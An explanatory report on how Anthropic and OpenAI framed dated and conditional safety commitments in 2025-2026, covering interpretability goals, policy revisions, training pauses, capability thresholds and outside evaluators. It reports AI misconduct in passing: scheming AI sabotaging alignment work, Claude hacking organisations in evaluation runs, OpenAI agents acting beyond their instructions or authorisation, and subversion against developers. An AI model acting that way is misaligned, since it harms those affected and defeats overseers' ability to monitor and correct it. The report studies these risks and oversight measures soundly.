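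The most serious gap is in research that has no reliable score. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish several ways automated alignment research could fail. A scheming AI might sabotage the work. People and AI together might find no solution, though people would at least know they had failed. The work could also look convincing but contain a critical mistake that nobody notices, so that people confidently use a misaligned system. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because benchmarks make this last failure less likely. Success on those faults therefore can't show that agents would avoid it on harder questions, such as whether a method that works today will work on a superintelligence.

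Wen and colleagues expect the main limit on alignment research to shift from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good evaluations. If people now spend 40% of their time on evaluation and agents take over everything else without needing any human time, the same people can do only 2.5 times as much work (1/0.4), far short of the hundredfold gain Leike had hoped for. But the researchers also report that the agents' ideas have so far been much quicker to check than to invent, which supports Leike's view that people can check research they did not produce. They do not expect this to last if developers reward agents only for results.

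Anthropic hopes that success on measurable problems will help with problems that have no clear score. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, people could use it to train agents to judge, for example, whether a research project is worth doing. This is still a hope because the results on code are uneven.

Chen and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict faults that nobody has seen yet. Researchers would give it only what people knew about one past generation of AI models, ask what would go wrong in the next, and score its predictions against the known faults of that next generation. This would be a useful test of work that the 2026 agents have not had to do, but even a good score would be based on models that people were able to study. The first model much more capable than people might fail in ways that have no precedent in the training data.

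## Dates and conditions in the labs' safety promises of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic dropped a conditional promise to pause and published a list of dated goals. OpenAI, which had set the best-known dated goal, began to argue instead for conditions requiring a company to show that its safeguards were good enough before it built a more capable model.

### Reliable interpretability by 2027

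Amodei's 2027 goal for interpretability stems from his doubt that developers can reliably detect deception by talking to a model. He compared that method to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. A model that was good at deceiving people would pass such a test. Amodei wanted evidence from inside the model, which is hard to get because its inner workings emerge in training rather than by design, and even its developers don't understand them in any detail.

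Recent research had made him optimistic. Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders, the technique OpenAI's team applied to GPT-4, to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. It had also begun to trace circuits, the chains of features that lead from a question to an answer. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which helps trigger one for Austin. In a more practical test, one group of researchers planted a fault in a model and several others tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

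Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so the 30 million found so far would be only about 3% of them. Anthropic had found a small number of circuits by hand and expected there to be millions. His long-term goal was a "brain scan" that would probably catch a wide range of problems, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as doctors use an MRI before and after treatment.

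The goal for 2027 was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei gave no numbers, and "by 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end. "Most" is the hardest word to define, because it requires an estimate of how many problems a model has. Researchers could estimate this by comparing two methods. Suppose interpretability finds 30 problems in a model, ordinary testing finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. Interpretability has then found 12 of the 20 problems found by testing, or 60%. If the two methods miss problems independently, interpretability has probably found about 60% of all the problems, so there are about 50 in total. But a well-hidden problem is likely to escape both methods, so the true total could be much higher.

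The best public evidence of progress is a few lines in an October 2026 update to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic wrote that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses alignment, and that all its recent system cards (the reports it publishes on new models) included evidence from it. This is real progress since April 2025, when Amodei described the company as only beginning to experiment with such uses. But Anthropic gave no detection rate, and a method could feature in every system card whether it found a fifth of a model's problems or four fifths.

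Anthropic also still finds serious problems by other means. In July 2026 it announced that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. One case isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, but most people would expect a goal about "most model problems" to cover it.

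Amodei also suggested using export controls on chips to gain time. If the controls gave democracies a lead of one or two years over China, democracies could use part of that lead to get interpretability ready. He was not yet asking American companies to slow down. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. By the autumn of 2026 he also wanted to slow AI development.

### From a pledge to pause to a list of goals

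Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eleven weeks after OpenAI's pledge. The policy had no deadline, but Anthropic promised to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the matching safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

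The usual reason is the one Leike gave in 2023 for not pausing alone. It is reasonable, but it applied just as well when Anthropic first made the promise.

GovAI lists three commitments that Anthropic still has to keep whatever its competitors do. For models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters, limits on access and security controls. When models reach a threshold for high-stakes sabotage, it will describe their capabilities and how it monitors them. When they reach the threshold for automating research, it will pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. The second commitment only requires Anthropic to report and the third only requires it to try, so neither requires it to stop anything.

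Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. A company should revise its rules as it learns more, but anyone who relies on one of the policy's conditions has to keep checking which version is in force.

Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The table shows its main dated goals, except for the retired alignment goal.

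| Goal | Due | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes for two experimental security projects | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | Anthropic says it "broadly achieved" them |
| Policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Automated search for weaknesses in safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Anthropic says it met the goal early |
| Automated investigation of attacks that misuse its models | 1 January 2027 | Open |
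| Central, AI-checked records of critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| A strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic had also reported meeting three smaller goals by July. It had started the two security projects, written an internal report on data retention and published a policy framework for governments.

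None of these goals strictly binds Anthropic. It calls the roadmap "subject to change" and writes that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't carry it out. It can still lower a goal because its priorities have changed, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applied. The wording of one goal, the framework on pace, allows for such a change, since Anthropic will publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided not to.

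Anthropic grades its own results. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, can check more than the public can because Anthropic shares an unredacted version of the roadmap with them. An employee who knows that a project stalled might object if Anthropic logged it as complete, but the company doesn't have to publish the objection.

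The public log lists no goal as simply missed. The security projects came closest to being missed, since Anthropic moved their deadline ten days before it was due. For one project, Anthropic prototyped how its main work would run under extreme security, including on computers cut off from outside networks. In May it had doubted that such isolation was feasible within a year or two. By October it planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon, but it had not done comparable work on physical security.

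The other project, first called "provable inference", aimed to check that a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights, the numbers that define the model, so that any tampering would be noticed. Anthropic built a prototype that does this on its live systems. It also renamed the project "inference verification" because it had decided that the original name implied a narrower approach than it needed. The engineers may have learned that a weaker guarantee is enough, or the goal may have become easier after Anthropic set it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the change, which allows outsiders to ask which of these happened.

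Alignment has fared worst. In October Anthropic retired its roadmap goal on upholding Claude's Constitution. It had done much of what it planned, but it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately faulty models less than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution, because the checks found nothing its other reviews had missed. These may be good reasons to change the work, but retiring the goal leaves the roadmap's alignment section without a dated goal, although the records due in January should help Anthropic notice misbehaving models.

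On the same page, Anthropic says its systems might fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. Its list still includes consistent alignment audits, which were part of the goal it retired.

The remaining alignment promise is a conditional one, that Anthropic will update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text, whether inside or outside the company. Until July 2026, the 90 days ran from a relevant internal update. If Anthropic rewrites the Constitution on 1 January and deploys such a model on 1 June, the deadline is the end of August. Under the old wording, it would have been 1 April. Anthropic recorded the change as a clarification.

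### OpenAI's pauses and the proposal for thresholds

OpenAI began tying its safety promises to conditions after its agents had repeatedly acted outside their instructions. It paused some training in the summer of 2026. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, a step it later said came "at a real competitive cost". The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

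On 28 September, according to KTVU, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are better evidence of caution than a promise would be, since OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue. But OpenAI decided when the pause began and what would be enough to end it. Everyone can see when a company misses a deadline, but outsiders may not notice when it ends a pause. At the end of November, TechCrunch was still asking OpenAI whether the pause was in force, according to the Greek technology site Infocom.

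On 22 November Pachocki published an essay calling for shared measures of AI progress and of how well people can monitor AI. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes the essay as the basis for the proposal that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November.

Altman and Brockman's first principle is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these limits can change as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. They argued that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. This is a large change from 2023, when OpenAI set out to align superintelligence and gave no upper limit on how capable it should become. Altman and Brockman did not mention the goal of solving superintelligence alignment by July 2027, but if they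 are right, meeting it would not be enough to make it safe to build AI with no limit on its capability.

The second principle would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In effect, OpenAI was asking for a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before frontier development continues. OpenAI already writes safety cases for its own models, but its proposal that every leading company meet a common standard is new.

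Such a standard needs a way to measure capability, and OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the text has N tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gave the i-th token a probability pᵢ before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and published how its own models had improved.

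Infocom reports that Pachocki acknowledged two weaknesses. One is that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. They may test on different texts, and they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16, while one that divides it into 200 has a perplexity of 2², or 4. Companies could fix this by agreeing on a text and calculating perplexity per character instead of per token.

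The other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as having a model reason step by step before it answers. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its model much better at research or hacking. This makes the additional tests OpenAI suggests essential, and any limit might end up depending mostly on them. Outsiders also can't yet check the figures OpenAI published, which come from its internal code.

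For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the safeguards to centre on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing. It says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This is a sensible place to start, because a company that can't tell what its model is doing will struggle to prove anything else about it. But OpenAI set no pass mark and gave no value for the threshold. It also left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

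### Anthropic's delay

A few hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down too. He had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company had moved the start of the model's pretraining from November to January.

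No incident prompted the six-week delay, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and Anthropic might extend it. Dozens of technical staff had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were to follow, including leaders of capabilities work. The delay is tied to a date, although the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites safety. Neither Gangwar nor Diario TI mentions a test that Anthropic must pass before training starts in January. The delay gives its researchers more time, but there is no assurance that it will be enough.

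Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones. This gives people some time to find a flaw before it can pass down the kind of chain that OpenAI planned in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for laws that include speed limits on this kind of self-improvement. According to Diario TI, he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for any much more capable model, with an exception for safety work and the option for a qualified agency to extend the wait. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposed.

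Amodei also wants regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Like OpenAI, he proposed no threshold values. Diario TI reports that he presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could drop them without breaking its word. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in a stock market debut on 19 November, and its new shareholders may not welcome delays. This is one reason Amodei wants a law, which would hold back his competitors too.

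Amodei's essay makes one more conditional promise, in brackets. He thinks AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is broader than anything in the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which nobody else can observe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei thought Anthropic would notice if he were wrong.

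### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could check whether a company's models had passed a threshold and whether its safeguards worked, so the public would not have to rely on the company's own claims.

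On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, and Mowshowitz described the agreements in detail. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developers. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not tried it in internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of some of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will use interpretability to study training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

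OpenAI says the assessors will get "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. These include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The company says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no standard yet for such assessments. It presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and several AI companies.

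Mowshowitz thought that last claim was plausible, but noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise. Employees can read the company's internal messages and talk to almost anyone, but the assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Employees also normally stay longer than four months. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed, since METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents. Mowshowitz considers checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments to be an evaluator's main job, and none of the four agreements covers it.

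Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the agreements a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to, given Altman's public promise. OpenAI had ostensibly fired the three for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. They therefore have a grievance, but they also knew firsthand how such work went.

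Mowshowitz still welcomed the agreements because he considers all four organisations credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. The agreements also improve on earlier arrangements in some ways. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, then approved which non-public information it could disclose. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

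OpenAI can still keep an embarrassing fact out of the report. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, but no record shows this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often the most capable ones.

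The agreements gave outsiders more access than they had in the spring but less than Altman had promised in September. The promise could shrink because "employee-level access" has no agreed definition, even though its everyday meaning is obvious. Altman didn't specify which systems the evaluators could use, how long they would stay or what they could publish. OpenAI settled these terms later, in negotiations where it controlled the access. Much the same had happened to the 2023 compute promise, where nobody had specified how to calculate the 20%.

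OpenAI has a fair argument for some limits on evaluators' access, because it can discipline an employee who leaks trade secrets, while an evaluator's job is to publish. Mowshowitz accepts that companies with nothing shameful to hide still have intellectual property to protect, and he thinks Anthropic isn't giving evaluators full employee-like access either. But both companies already knew in September that they had secrets. Nathan Calvin, another critic of the agreements' narrow scope, called the agreements reasonable collaborations, and Mowshowitz agreed that they could be a good first step. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up in early 2027 with access to more models, which will be an early sign of whether access is growing.

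### When progress is faster or slower than expected

Promises tied to dates and promises tied to conditions fail in different circumstances. Suppose a company expects a dangerous capability to arrive in 2029, and the safeguards against it will take two years to build. The company could promise to have the safeguards by the end of 2028, or it could promise not to train a model with that capability until they are ready.

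If the capability arrives as early as July 2027, the company can go 18 months without safeguards and still keep the dated promise. Under the conditional promise, it must wait until the safeguards are ready. That wait will also last 18 months if the company starts building them only when it sees the capability coming, six months ahead, and competitors may overtake it in that time.

If AI progress is slow and the capability arrives only in 2034, a company with the dated promise builds the safeguards more than five years early. It spends the money sooner than it needs to, and the safeguards may be for a kind of model that nobody uses any more. Under the conditional promise, the company does not have to start until 2032, and every year until then it can find a better use for the money. A date does more to stop people putting the work off, though a condition protects better against surprise.

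A company is also most tempted to drop its condition when the wait is long. Anthropic removed its promise to pause when it was competing with several other companies at the frontier. OpenAI says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and it wants shared standards so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. If all the leading companies accepted the same thresholds, waiting would hurt each of them much less. They would still have to agree on the thresholds, and someone would have to detect violations.

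A condition also works only if someone notices in time that it applies. If a capability doubles every four months and the company tests for it every six, a model just below the threshold at one test could be about 2.8 times (2^1.5) as capable by the next. Testing more often would help, as would setting the threshold well below the dangerous level.

Even a promise with a date is hard to check when the company judges its own work. Anthropic will decide whether the records of AI development it promised for 1 January 2027 are complete, just as it decided that it had "broadly achieved" its security projects. Checking a conditional promise means judging whether the model has passed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company usually holds the evidence for both. Mowshowitz worries that a company determined to game its risk reports could do so even if the law required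 them, and that nobody has explained who would audit them.

OpenAI faces one outside check with legal force. When it restructured, state attorneys general obtained commitments about how it makes safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on the restructuring, argues that these commitments cover decisions like those OpenAI made in 2026 about how to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume training after only part of a problem had been fixed. It also argues that the nonprofit that controls such decisions is accountable for them. The group is a critic of OpenAI, and an attorney general might read the commitments more narrowly. But attorneys general can demand documents, so they are much better placed than readers of the company's blog to find out why a pause ended.

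Companies can reinterpret both dated and conditional promises. With a dated promise, they usually do this by keeping the deadline and relaxing the outcome, as Anthropic may have done when "provable inference" became "inference verification". With a conditional promise, they can argue about what counts as "sufficient" safeguards or a "much more capable" model, or move the trigger, as Anthropic did with the 90-day rule for its Constitution. They can also delay the test that would show that the condition applies. Such a delay is harder to detect than a relaxed outcome, because a company that sets a date has to account for itself at a known time, whereas outsiders don't know when to ask about a threshold.

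Amodei's proposed waiting period combines a condition with a date, since it starts when a model is judged capable enough and ends a fixed number of days later. Someone still has to make that first judgement, but nobody has to decide when the wait is over.

OpenAI has set a date for its automated AI researcher, March 2028, but not for the safeguards that such a system would need. For those it has only the principle that they must be sufficient. If they aren't ready by March 2028, OpenAI will have to miss its date or settle for weaker safeguards. Unless the companies or governments have agreed on a standard by then, OpenAI will make that choice itself.
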